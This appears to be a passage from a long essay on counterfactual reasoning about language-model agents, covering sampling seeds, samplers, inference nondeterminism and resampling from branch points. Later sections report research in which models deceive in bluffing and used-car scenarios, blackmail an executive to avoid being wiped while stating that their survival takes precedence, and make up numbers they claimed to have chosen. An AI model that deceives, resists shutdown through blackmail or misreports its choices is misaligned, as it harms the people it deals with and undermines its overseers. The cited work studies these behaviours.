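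### Three per cent, eighty-eight per cent and an extra space

The disagreement hardly matters for the deleted file. Beckers's method gives a 3% chance that the agent would have deleted it anyway, and the Gumbel-max sampler gives 3.4%.

The two readings give different answers to the opposite question. Suppose the agent ran without the line and, against the odds, deleted the file. Would it have deleted the file if the line had been there? The natural answer is that it certainly would have, because the line makes deletion far more likely. The Gumbel-max sampler gives the same answer for a single choice between "delete" and "keep". On the chances-only reading, the probability is 88%, because the agent would have made a new random choice and might have kept the file.

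The opposite question is also the one that Pearl's method constrains least without an assumption about the coupling. Beckers describes the probabilities of counterfactuals in deterministic models as "entirely unbounded", and illustrates this with two models that have the same chance $p$ of the outcome under the actual condition and the same chance $q$ under the alternative. In one model, the outcome certainly would not have happened under the alternative, which requires $p + q \le 1$. In the other, it certainly would have, which requires $q \ge p$. In the original question about the deleted file, $p$ is 0.88 and $q$ is 0.03, so the second requirement fails and the answer can vary only between 0 and 3.4%. In the opposite question, $p$ is 0.03 and $q$ is 0.88, so both requirements hold and any answer from 0 to 100% is possible.

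Another test is to suppose that nothing changed. If the prompt had been what it actually was, the agent would have done what it actually did. An ordinary rerun does not give this answer, since it ends in deletion only 88% of the time. Beckers's rule does, because all the inputs are the actual ones and every update applies. His theorem does not cover this case, since it applies only to prompts that differ from the actual one. Beckers criticizes a rival theory by Fausto Barbero for failing this test. Barbero reads "if Alice flipped the coin" as being about flipping it again, which Beckers says is a prediction about a later toss.

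The drawback of this rule is that probabilities can change abruptly. Deletion is certain if the prompt is exactly the same, but adding one space that barely affects the network's scores gives every token new inputs and lowers the probability of deletion to about 88%. Beckers gives an extreme example in which a variable takes any value from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, whatever its input. Suppose it actually took the value 1. Under his rule, it would have had only a one in a thousand chance of taking that value if the input had been different, even though the input doesn't affect any of the probabilities.

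Someone who thinks the choice of token is genuinely a matter of chance can accept this. Phillips accepted something similar when he said that your rival would probably have lost the lottery if you had scratched your nose. But the result also depends on how we draw the model. If we leave out the connection because we think the input does not affect the variable, the rule holds the value at 1. The probabilities are the same either way, so we cannot use them to decide which model is right.

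### Independence is also a coupling

Treating what happened and what would have happened as independent is itself an assumption about how they are related, although Beckers presents his answer as what remains once we stop inventing connections between them. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) develops a mathematical theory in which the actual and imagined worlds can share any amount of information, from none, when they are independent, to as much as possible, when they are synchronized. In this theory, independence is one modelling choice among many.

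The chances-only view is sometimes clearly the right one. Beckers cites an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. Suppose the player spins the six-chamber gun, fires and dies. How likely is it that the player would have died with the other gun? If the outcomes are independent, the probability is 1/7. If we couple them as closely as the chances allow, it is 6/7. The second answer is hard to believe, because each gun has its own cylinder and the spin of one has no bearing on the spin of the other. With a language model, however, the same sampler makes the choice under both prompts, and the two sides disagree about whether anything carries over from one prompt to the other.

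In other cases, independence gives strange results. Suppose a line in the prompt has no effect, so the chance of deletion is 0.5 with or without it. If the two outcomes are independent, then in a quarter of runs the agent deletes the file but would have kept it without the line, and in another quarter it keeps the file but would have deleted it without the line. An evaluator who read these figures as counts of real cases would report that, in half the runs, a line with no effect determined whether the agent deleted the file.

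Beckers answers that the potential outcomes that did not come about are artefacts of the mathematics, and that independence is a "formal tool" for making them irrelevant. On his view, the evaluator would be wrong to treat them as facts about each occasion. His rule avoids the problem by updating the probabilities directly, without a table of what the agent would have done under each condition.

In this form, Beckers's view is very close to Lewis's. Both reject conditional excluded middle, and both say that without the line there would have been a 3% chance of deletion, with the chance inside the consequent. Lewis gives the chance of deletion in worlds with the line and the chance in worlds without it, but assigns no probability to the combination. Beckers multiplies the chance that the agent deletes the file with the line by the chance that it keeps the file without the line, and gets a probability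 of 85.36% that it would do both.

Beckers's two versions of the theory assign different probabilities to some combinations of claims. For an agent that ran with the line, one such combination is that without the line it would have deleted the file and that without the line it would have kept it. The version with potential outcomes gives this combination a probability of zero, since no single outcome can be both. The version without them treats the two halves as separate claims and multiplies their probabilities, which gives $0.03 \times 0.97$, or about 2.9%. Beckers leaves open which version is better. For Lewis the question does not arise, because "there would have been a 3% chance of deletion" and "there would have been a 97% chance of survival" are both true.

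They also differ about causes. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) says that an outcome counterfactually depends on an earlier event if the outcome might have been different without it, and that such dependence is arguably enough for causation. This is a very weak condition for a language model. Every token in the prompt is an input to every token in the response, and with an unrestricted sampler at a temperature above zero, almost any response might have been different. The deletion would then depend on the line about tidying, on the greeting at the top of the prompt and on a stray comma. Lewis's 1986 account avoids this result because it requires that the chance of deletion would have been very much lower without the cause.

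## Does a recorded seed settle what the model would have said?

Lewis's argument is about genuine chance, and a pseudo-random generator contains none, because the seed fixes every number it produces. Its randomness is counterfeit chance, and the seed is an ordinary hidden feature of the kind Lewis accepted. If the log records the seed, it isn't hidden at all. It seems that an investigator only has to remove the line from the prompt, rerun the agent with the same seed and see whether it deletes the file.

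For some runs, a recorded seed does settle what the model would have said, and Lewis's argument gives no reason to doubt it in those cases. But what follows from a seed depends on the sampler, the rest of the computation and when the computer drew the seed.

### One seed and several samplers

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, and the sampler picked B under the actual prompt.

| | A | B | C |
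|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actual prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the other prompt | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The simple sampler that lays the probabilities end to end uses inverse-transform sampling, which picks the first token at which the running total of the probabilities exceeds the random number $u$. In the order A, B, C, the totals under the actual prompt are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so picking B means $u$ was between 0.5 and 0.8. Under the other prompt the totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. C's range is then 0.5 to 1, so with the same $u$ the model would certainly have produced C.

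In the order B, A, C, the running totals under the actual prompt are 0.3, 0.8 and 1, so $u$ was below 0.3. Under the other prompt they are 0.3, 0.5 and 1, so the model would certainly have produced B again. It would have produced B in the four of the six possible orders that put B first or last, and C in the two that put B in the middle.

A sampler might instead sort the tokens from most to least probable each time. The order is A, B, C under the actual prompt and C, B, A under the other. B's stretch runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in both cases, so the sampler would still have picked B. This sampler behaves the same as the one with the fixed order A, B, C under the actual prompt, but with the same seed the two would have produced different tokens under the other prompt.

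Gumbel-max sampling gives a probability unless someone saved the noise. To work it out, let $E_t = e^{-U_t}$ for each token $t$. Picking the highest total of log probability and noise is the same as picking the smallest value of $E_t/D_t$, where $D_t$ is the token's probability. The $E_t$ are independent and follow the standard exponential distribution, for which

$$P(E_A > aE_B \ \text{and}\ E_C > cE_B) = \frac{1}{1+a+c}.$$

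B wins under the actual prompt if $E_A > \tfrac{5}{3}E_B$ and $E_C > \tfrac{2}{3}E_B$. It wins under the other prompt if $E_A > \tfrac{2}{3}E_B$ and $E_C > \tfrac{5}{3}E_B$. To win under both, it needs $E_A$ and $E_C$ to exceed $\tfrac{5}{3}E_B$, so

$$P(\text{B under the other prompt} \mid \text{B under the actual one}) = \frac{1/(1+\tfrac{5}{3}+\tfrac{5}{3})}{0.3} = \frac{0.231}{0.3} \approx 0.77.$$

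The remaining 0.23 goes to C. A cannot win, because its probability fell while B's stayed the same.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform, order A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inverse transform, order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max, noise not saved | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Running the model again | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For any given prompt, all four methods give the same token probabilities. If someone had saved the noise, we could replace the 0.77 with a definite B or C, but on the chances-only reading, the probabilities in the last row are the complete answer.

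This variety doesn't show that the matter is unsettled, because the computer ran one particular sampler. That sampler is as much a part of the computer's history as the seed, so the closest worlds contain the same sampler. But the investigator can't choose between B and C if the log gives the seed without the version of the sampling software.

### When the same seed gives something else

Replaying the original run is easier than working out a counterfactual. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model will write the same text if their setups and generator states match and their calculations are deterministic. The copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same random number and pick the same token, so they have the same context for the next token, and so on to the end. With a different prompt, the contexts differ from the start. Only the random numbers can still match, and only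 if the software assigns each one to the right token.

Chatzi and colleagues describe a case where reusing the seed fails. A model outputs "My favorite color is blue" and then another sentence. To find out how it would have continued if "blue" had been "purple", we might give it the text up to and including "purple" and restart it with the original seed. But the random number generator would then start again from its first number, which was originally used to sample "My". If each word is one token, the token after "purple" should be sampled with the sixth number.

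Changing the length of the prompt can cause a similar problem, depending on how the noise is numbered. In the model that Chatzi and colleagues use, the first noise value belongs to the first token of the response. In Beckers's deterministic model of the same process, the numbering starts at the beginning of the prompt. With Beckers's numbering, if we remove an eight-token line from the prompt, the noise that picked the first token of the original response picks the ninth token of the new one.

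Some software speeds up generation by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the acceptance rules are meant to preserve the large model's probabilities. But a given seed may produce a different token than it would without this feature. Switching the feature on could therefore change many settled counterfactuals without changing any of the chances.

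Dropping unlikely tokens can also change the counterfactual probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the sampler in the three-token example drops C under the actual prompt and A under the other. We can then infer nothing about the noise for C from B's win, because the sampler had already dropped C. The Gumbel-max probability that B would still have won falls from 0.77 to 0.62. Chatzi and colleagues warn that their method no longer guarantees counterfactual stability when the sampler drops tokens in this way.

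Even the probabilities may vary between runs with the same context. Computers round numbers to limited precision at each step, so the order of additions can change the sum. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

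Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The sampler should have taken the highest-scoring token every time, yet the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other eight in "New York City".

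Thinking Machines traced the variation to the size of the batches in which a server handles several users' requests together. Batch size affects the order of additions. The usual explanation had been that a chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. If the server received exactly the same set of requests, it would give exactly the same results. So the 0.8% frequency of "New York City" was also counterfeit chance, and the hidden feature was other people's traffic. That traffic would settle a counterfactual only if it would have reached the server in the same batches, and a shorter prompt might have changed the batches because it takes less time to process.

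Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these routines raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvements. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that evaluation runs and safety audits need exact reproducibility, while many other uses don't. It criticizes current systems for imposing exact reproducibility on every request or on none.

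Rounding changes the sampler's choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. *DiFR* (2025) gives a way to measure how close a choice was. Its method checks whether a company is running the model it claims to run by comparing each token with the one a reference copy would pick with the same seed. For Gumbel-max sampling, the score is based on the gap between the two tokens' totals. In the earlier calculation for the agent, "keep" beat "delete" by 0.37 to −2.31 when the line was absent. That gap of 2.68 is far larger than ordinary rounding differences, so the answer for that choice is secure. A long response is less secure because it contains many choices, and a different token at a single near-tie can change everything after it.

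*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that even with a fixed seed, a different order of computation can also change the sequence of random numbers the generator produces.

Investigators who use a model over the internet may have no seed to reuse. Some companies let customers set one, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these companies may promise only their best effort to reproduce an output, because the systems behind the service can change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a company may replace a model with a new version under the same name. OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" with its seed setting to help customers notice such changes.

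Without the seed, an investigator can't work out what the model would have said, but the answer may be settled anyway, just as a clockwork randomizer's result is settled even if nobody can see the gears. An investigator who has the seed should first replay the original prompt. If the agent doesn't delete the file again, something in the setup differs from the original run, so the result without the line is unreliable too. A successful replay is evidence that the sampler is the right one and the calculations are accurate, but it cannot show that the software will match the noise to the right tokens once the prompt changes.

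### Before the prompt or after it

Suppose an operator set the seed to 7 in the configuration a week before anyone wrote the prompt. That setting is part of the history that carries over, so the closest worlds where the prompt lacks the line have the same seed. If we also specify the shorter prompt's exact wording, and the calculations are reproducible, the agent either deletes the file in all of these worlds or keeps it in all of them.

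Other software takes its seed from the clock, like the sampler in Beckers's Tuesday example. The time can change even if the supposition doesn't mention it, since an operator who leaves out a line will probably finish typing a few seconds sooner. If the seed is the time in milliseconds, each slightly different moment gives a different seed, and nothing makes one of these moments closer than the rest. The agent deletes the file in about 3% of these worlds and keeps it in the others. So on Lewis's theory neither outcome is settled, because the supposition doesn't specify a seed, even though nothing in the computer is a matter of chance. The problem doesn't arise if a script sends the prompt at exactly noon whatever the prompt contains.

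A server might instead draw its seed after the prompt arrives, from a device that measures physical noise. Suppose the device's output is genuinely a matter of chance, and it gave 7. If the rest of the run was deterministic, the draw was the only chance event in it. The chance that the agent would delete the file was 0.88 before the draw and 1 immediately after it, even though the model had not yet produced any tokens.

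Recording this seed does not settle the counterfactual on Lewis's view. Let $A$ be the supposition that the line is absent, $S$ the claim that the seed is 7, and $K$ the claim that the agent keeps the file. Replaying the run without the line shows that

$$(A \ \text{and}\ S) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} K.$$

To conclude that the agent would have kept the file if the line had been absent, we also need

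$$A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S.$$

Lewis would reject this second claim. The draw happened after the imagined history diverged from the actual one, so the device might have given a different number.

Morgenbesser's coin suggests that the seed would have been the same if the prompt had been different, because the prompt affects the device that generates the seed no more than the gambler's bet affects the coin. Imagine two servers that use the same kind of device, one drawing its seed a minute before the prompt arrives and the other a minute after. Both logs show a seed of 7, and both replays end with the file intact. Lewis's view implies that only the first server's log settles what would have happened. Phillips, who would not hold the poker player's cards fixed, might accept this difference.

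Edgington's rule, which would hold the draw fixed, seems better for this purpose. The rule relies on causation, which is a problem for Lewis's project but not for an investigator, who can check the server's design to see whether the prompt could have influenced the device.

The line could sometimes have influenced which random numbers the agent received. If several requests share one generator, each takes the next number when it needs one. Without the line, the agent might have written a shorter plan, and another user's request would then have taken some of the numbers the agent received.

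### Seed 7 and another try

People also ask what would have happened with the same prompt but different randomness. Suppose the agent ran with the line and seed 4, and deleted the file. The claim "If we had used seed 7, it would have kept the file" specifies the seed, so if the system is reproducible, we can test the claim by running the agent with seed 7.

"If the seed had been different, it would have kept the file" does not specify which other seed. A good generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated sequences, so being next to 4 is no reason to treat seed 5 as the alternative. Lewis's ranking also gives little or no weight to such approximate similarity. If the software accepts $2^{32}$ seeds, roughly 3.8 billion of the 4.3 billion lead to deletion. With a different seed, the agent might or might not have kept the file.

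"If we had sampled again" is different once more, because it adds a second attempt after the first. What would have happened depends on how the software handles its generator:

- If it resets the generator to seed 4 before every run, the second attempt would have repeated the first.
- If the generator carries on from where it stopped, its state at that point settles the second result, provided that we know what else would have used it in the meantime.
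- If the software takes a new seed from a chancy physical device, there is only a 12% chance that the agent would have kept the file.

So sampling again is a good way to estimate the chances only if the software changes the random numbers each time. If an evaluator runs the agent with seeds 1 to 100 and counts 88 deletions, each run shows what the agent does with one particular seed. Together, the runs are evidence about the proportion of all seeds that lead to deletion. That proportion is an objective fact about a deterministic program, and some philosophers would count such a fact as a chance.

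### Can a deterministic system have chances?

Beckers's view that the seed is just an implementation detail would be easier to defend if the model's probabilities were real chances even when the seed fixes the result.

Lewis denied that chance is compatible with determinism. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, quotes him as saying that even a world with chance in it has none inside its "deterministic enclaves". A computer running from a fixed seed looks like such an enclave, whatever quantum physics implies about the rest of the world.

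Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) sets out three arguments by Jonathan Schaffer for Lewis's position. One starts from the principle that if an outcome has some chance of happening, it happens in some possible world with the same laws and history up to that time. In every world with the same laws and history as ours, including the agent's weights, prompt and seed, the agent deletes the file. So there was no chance that the agent would keep it.

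Glynn replies that chances belong to levels of description. His example is a cross between two pea plants that each carry both versions of the gene for pea shape and of the gene for pea colour. Mendel's laws of inheritance give a 25% chance that the offspring will have two matching copies of each gene. These laws could hold even in a world where the movements of particles settle the result in advance. The chance would then be 25% at the level of genetics and either 0 or 1 at the level of particles. Glynn counts both as genuine chances. Like laws about particles, Mendel's laws support counterfactuals, predictions and explanations, and are confirmed by experiments.

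A language model's policy can be described in a similar way. It gives a 0.88 chance of deletion whichever generator supplies the random numbers, and repeated runs can confirm the figure. On Glynn's account, the chance could be 0.88 at the level of the policy and 1 at the level of the machine.

But this does not support the chances-only reading. Glynn says that if there is a fact about how the particles would have been arranged, then "there would have been a chance of 1" and "there would have been a chance of 0.25" can both be true of the same cross. Likewise, if seed 7 carries over and leads to "keep", the agent would have kept the file, even though deletion would have had a 3% chance at the level of the policy. Lewis thought that chances between 0 and 1 required indeterminism, so he could infer from such a chance that the outcome was unsettled. Anyone who accepts such chances in a deterministic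 computer cannot make that inference. Glynn adds that if there is no fact about how the particles would have been arranged, only the 25% claim is true. The agent whose seed comes from the clock is in this position.

Loewer reaches a similar view about chance from Lewis's theory of laws, in which the laws belong to the system that best combines simplicity with information about the world. That system could include a probability distribution over the initial conditions of a deterministic universe, because the distribution adds very little complexity and explains such facts as why ice melts in warm water. Lewis's theory would then supply chances in a deterministic world, although Lewis denied that there could be any.

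We could treat seeds as the initial conditions of a run and give them all equal probability. This works well for a service that uses a new seed each time, but less well for a developer who always uses seed 7, because a thousand runs from the same context would then produce a thousand deletions or none. The figure of 0.88 would describe results across other seeds, which this developer never uses.

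Briggs's *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance* also defends deterministic chances on a broadly Lewisian theory, but these chances do not vary with time as Lewis's do. Engineers use a model's probabilities in much the same way. After the computer has drawn the seed, they would still say that the prompt gives a 0.88 chance of deletion, whereas Lewis would say that the chance has become 1.

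Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance*, comes closest to explaining why the seed sometimes seems irrelevant. He thinks Glynn's and Loewer's accounts fail, and connects chance to ability instead. On his account, an outcome has some chance of happening if and only if it can happen, and what can happen depends on which facts we hold fixed. He borrows an example from Lewis, who could speak Finnish given the structure of his larynx but not given his schooling. Both statements are objectively true, and the conversation determines which one a speaker means.

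Given only the model and the prompt, the agent could have kept the file it deleted, but it could not have done so given the seed as well. A developer comparing prompts has no reason to hold the seed fixed, so Beckers's reading suits that conversation. But Eagle also assumes that once someone mentions a fact, the rest of the conversation usually has to be consistent with it. So when an investigator reads the seed out of the log and asks what would have happened in that run, the answer has to take the seed into account.

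## Measuring how the chances change within a single response

When we ask what a model would have done, we can hold its seed fixed or let it vary, and we can do the same with the text it has already written. Suppose the agent's prompt includes the line about tidying, and the agent reasons in writing before it acts. At the start, its chance of deleting the file is 0.88. If it writes "some of these files may still be in use", the chance might fall to 0.60. If it then adds "but nobody has opened this one since March", the chance might rise to 0.95. The chance changes with each sentence, as it did with each turn in Lewis's labyrinth.

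Let $p_t$ be the chance of some final outcome just before the model picks token $t$, and let $p_{t+1}(w)$ be the chance just after it has picked the token $w$. Then

$$p_t = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{text so far})\; p_{t+1}(w).$$

The chance of deletion before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by how likely the model is to pick that token. A token can therefore raise the chance of deletion only if the model might have picked another token that would have lowered it.

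### Resampling from a branch point

Researchers estimate these chances by resampling. They choose a branch point, the place in a prompt or response from which to sample continuations. They keep the preceding text or replace part of it, then have the model continue many times with fresh noise. They count the outcomes and repeat the process at other branch points.

If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ continuations ends in deletion, the standard error of that share is

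$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true chance. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in deletion when the branch point comes just before the sentence about March, and 95 of 100 when it comes just after. The standard errors of these two estimates are 0.049 and 0.022. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.054. The rise of 0.35 is more than six times that, so the sentence almost certainly raised the chance.

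If the second count had been 66, the rise of 0.06 would have been smaller than its standard error of 0.068, and the sentence might have had no effect. The researchers would need about 500 continuations at each branch point for a rise of 0.06 to equal two standard errors. They also have to allow for the number of comparisons, because in a response of 144 sentences, six or seven neighbouring pairs of branch points would differ by more than two standard errors even if no sentence had any effect.

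Perfect agreement among the continuations also does not prove that an outcome is fixed. If the agent still had a 3% chance of keeping the file, all 100 continuations would end in deletion about one time in twenty.

### Where answers become nearly fixed

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled GPT-3.5's responses to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each token position, they tried every token that had at least a 5% chance and sampled 30 continuations from each.

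In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start, its most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, with a chance of about 40%. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly all continuations gave the answer Mia Sara, an actress born on 19 June of a different year. Someone who looked only at the end of the response would have concluded that this answer had been nearly certain from the start.

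A statistical test found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, but in none about coin flips. Some changes came at unexpected places. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may effectively decide on an answer as they write. For example, a language model that accidentally writes "hole" instead of "hotel" might change the story to fit, which a person probably wouldn't do.

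Thirty samples give a jagged curve even when the chances hardly change. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 samples at every token for two questions, and up to 200 per position for a hundred questions, using two eight-billion-parameter models. With more samples, most of the curve became smooth, with only a few sharp changes left. The noise shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the formula predicts. Much of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens was therefore sampling error.

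Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences instead. They chose ten maths problems that a reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They sampled 100 continuations from each sentence boundary and treated the answer as fixed once more than 98% of them agreed. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer most. Calculations changed it less, apparently because once the model had chosen a method, it would have done much the same calculation anyway. Because the researchers chose only problems with uncertain outcomes, their results can't show how often answers are still undecided when a model starts to write.

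The largest of these experiments concerns deception. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations where misleading someone would be to their advantage, such as a bluffing game and the sale of a used car with hidden defects, without telling them to deceive. They sampled 50 continuations at about 15 sentence boundaries in each of 100,000 responses. They counted a sentence as a commitment to deception if it raised the chance of a deceptive outcome by more than 0.3 (about three standard errors).

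Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive responses contained such a sentence, depending on the model. On average, the sentence came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. The other deceptive responses may have become deceptive gradually, or the models may have been likely to deceive from the start. A chance that is already 0.8 cannot rise by 0.3. This might explain why only 16% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive responses had a sharp rise, while 71% of its honest ones had a sharp fall.

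A jump in the success rate can also come from a limit on the length of the continuation. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) had two small models continue from various points in their solutions to 89 maths problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Some solutions seemed to contain a breakthrough, after which most continuations succeeded. But with 4,096 tokens, one of the models could solve the same problems from almost the beginning, so the apparent breakthrough was only the point at which the remaining work fitted into the shorter limit.

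Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model showed a large advantage from the earlier text that a moderately longer fresh start could not match. The earlier text still helped, mostly by saving tokens. So whether a passage "made the difference" depends on whether the alternative is an earlier branch point or a new attempt, and on how many tokens the model has to finish.

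*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) reports that responses with the same final answer differed greatly in how the chances changed along the way. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) offers a way to find useful branch points with less computation, by looking for tokens where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly increases. Continuations from these points reached more varied conclusions than continuations from elsewhere.

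### Sentences the model would not have written

Suppose an investigator asks whether the agent would have deleted the file if it had not written the sentence about March. This could mean at least three things:

- The model picks again at that point and may write the same sentence.
- It writes something with a different meaning there, but may return to the idea later.
- It never expresses the idea, there or anywhere later.

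Bogdan and colleagues mainly used the second meaning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, also tested the third. In their main scenario, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 responses in which the model blackmailed the executive, and resampled each sentence 100 times. To remove an idea completely, they resampled again whenever it came back.

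Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed the chance of blackmail. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. Part of that effect is to be expected, since a response that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail. The self-preservation result is more informative because it counts against taking those sentences as the reason for the blackmail. Macar and colleagues note, however, that the text may not reveal everything that happens inside a model.

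They also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Researchers call a sentence *on-policy* if the model might plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. Off-policy sentences, which were written by hand or taken from other models or from the same model in another context, mostly had effects near zero. On-policy sentences, which the model produced at that point and they selected for the intended meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

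The difference must come from the sentence's wording and how well it fits what precedes it, because the model's probabilities depend only on the text in its context, not on who wrote it. Macar and colleagues found that the off-policy sentences often seemed out of place, and that the model ignored or soon overrode them.

An experiment with handwritten text still measures a real counterfactual chance, the chance of blackmail if someone had inserted exactly those words. But it may badly underestimate how much it would have mattered if the model had come to doubt the plan in its own way. Keeping the later text after changing a sentence does not solve the problem because, as *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) points out, the combination may be one the model would never have produced.

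### Twenty questions

In all these experiments, nobody disputes that the model eventually gives an answer. In the game of twenty questions, the player also assumes that the model had chosen an object earlier.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues discuss this game in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). The model says it has thought of something, answers yes-or-no questions, and names the object when the player gives up. If the player regenerates this last answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never commits to one object. Each answer only narrows the set of objects it might name. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom demonstration, compares it to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which nobody chooses an object at the start.

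A model that names a different object on the second try may still have chosen one earlier and then misreported it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, rules this out for a simple case. The prompt told two open-weight models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". At that stage, every game had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so nothing could distinguish a game about option 3 from one about option 8. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options.

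When the context instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%. When a model sampled an option and the pick stayed in the text, its later answers agreed with the pick about 99% of the time. So these models could keep to a choice that was in their context. Shkolnikov uses *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice.

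In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised a test that doesn't require the model to reveal anything. They told 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. A model that had chosen a number and answered honestly would say yes to exactly one of these questions, so its chances of saying yes should add up to 1 across the ten numbers. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always said no.

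A total of 1 is necessary for a hidden choice but doesn't prove there was one. For example, one version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and almost zero when it had forty.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman and has shown the player the pattern "_ a _ e". The secret word could be "game" or "cake", and the player guesses "m". The right reply is yes if the word is "game" and no if it is "cake", but a model that sees only the public conversation has the same probability of saying yes in either case. So it can't guarantee a reply that fits the secret word.

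The proof works only if the secret can vary between games. A model that always chose "cake" could play consistently from the public conversation alone, because the word would be fixed by its weights. Most players would not call this choosing a word for the game.

Some models reason privately before they reply and could write down a word there, but Baldelli and colleagues explain that standard chat services discard this reasoning after each turn. A model that chose a word this way did make a choice, but its later replies do not depend on it. Keeping the private reasoning, or giving the model private notes, can solve the problem. People who use ordinary chat services may not notice the loss. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes five number-guessing games in which ChatGPT said every time that it had picked a number. When asked for the number, it made one up four times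 and once said it had forgotten.

A recorded seed can settle what the model would have said if the player had given up, even if the model never had an object in mind. For example, it might settle that the model would have said "teapot" after the twelfth question. One question later, the sampler would have used different noise, and the model might have said "kettle".

### Answers that come before the reasoning

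Other experiments suggest that a model's answer is often settled well before the model writes it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer at once. Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its answer at some point in only 32% of cases. On average, it wrote another 760 tokens after its answer last changed.

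But forcing an answer shows what the model would have said if it had to stop there, which may differ from what it would have said if it had continued and checked its work. The two methods also rank sentences differently. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations had the largest effect on forced answers but mattered less than plans when the model was free to continue.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using probes, which are small programs trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. The probes could identify a model's final answer far earlier than another model could by reading the written reasoning. The gap was widest for easy questions that mainly required recall. On hard science questions, the models' answers seemed to develop more as they reasoned.

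Probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, rather than what it will be, require more caution. Bulut tested one on public data from another reasoning model. Applied after only four tokens, the probe predicted which solutions would be correct with a score of 0.849, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.496 when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. The probe was detecting which problems were hard, and on average it could not predict whether a particular attempt would succeed.

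A model's early internal commitment to an answer does not give Lewis's objector a new kind of hidden feature. For a given model, the internal activity at a branch point depends only on the text so far, apart from small rounding differences. Every continuation starts with the same activity, so the resampling rate already includes its influence. If a probe finds the answer "B" and 99% of continuations end with B, the answer is nearly fixed even though the model hasn't written it yet. If only 60% end with B, the probe has found a tendency, and the model may still give a different answer.

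### What a resampling rate says

A resampling rate estimates a counterfactual chance, which is how likely an outcome would have been if the model had continued from a particular text with fresh sampling noise. When that text is only the prompt, this is the chance that Beckers's simple semantics gives. The rate alone doesn't determine how the original run would have ended, because that also depends on the run's own sampling noise.

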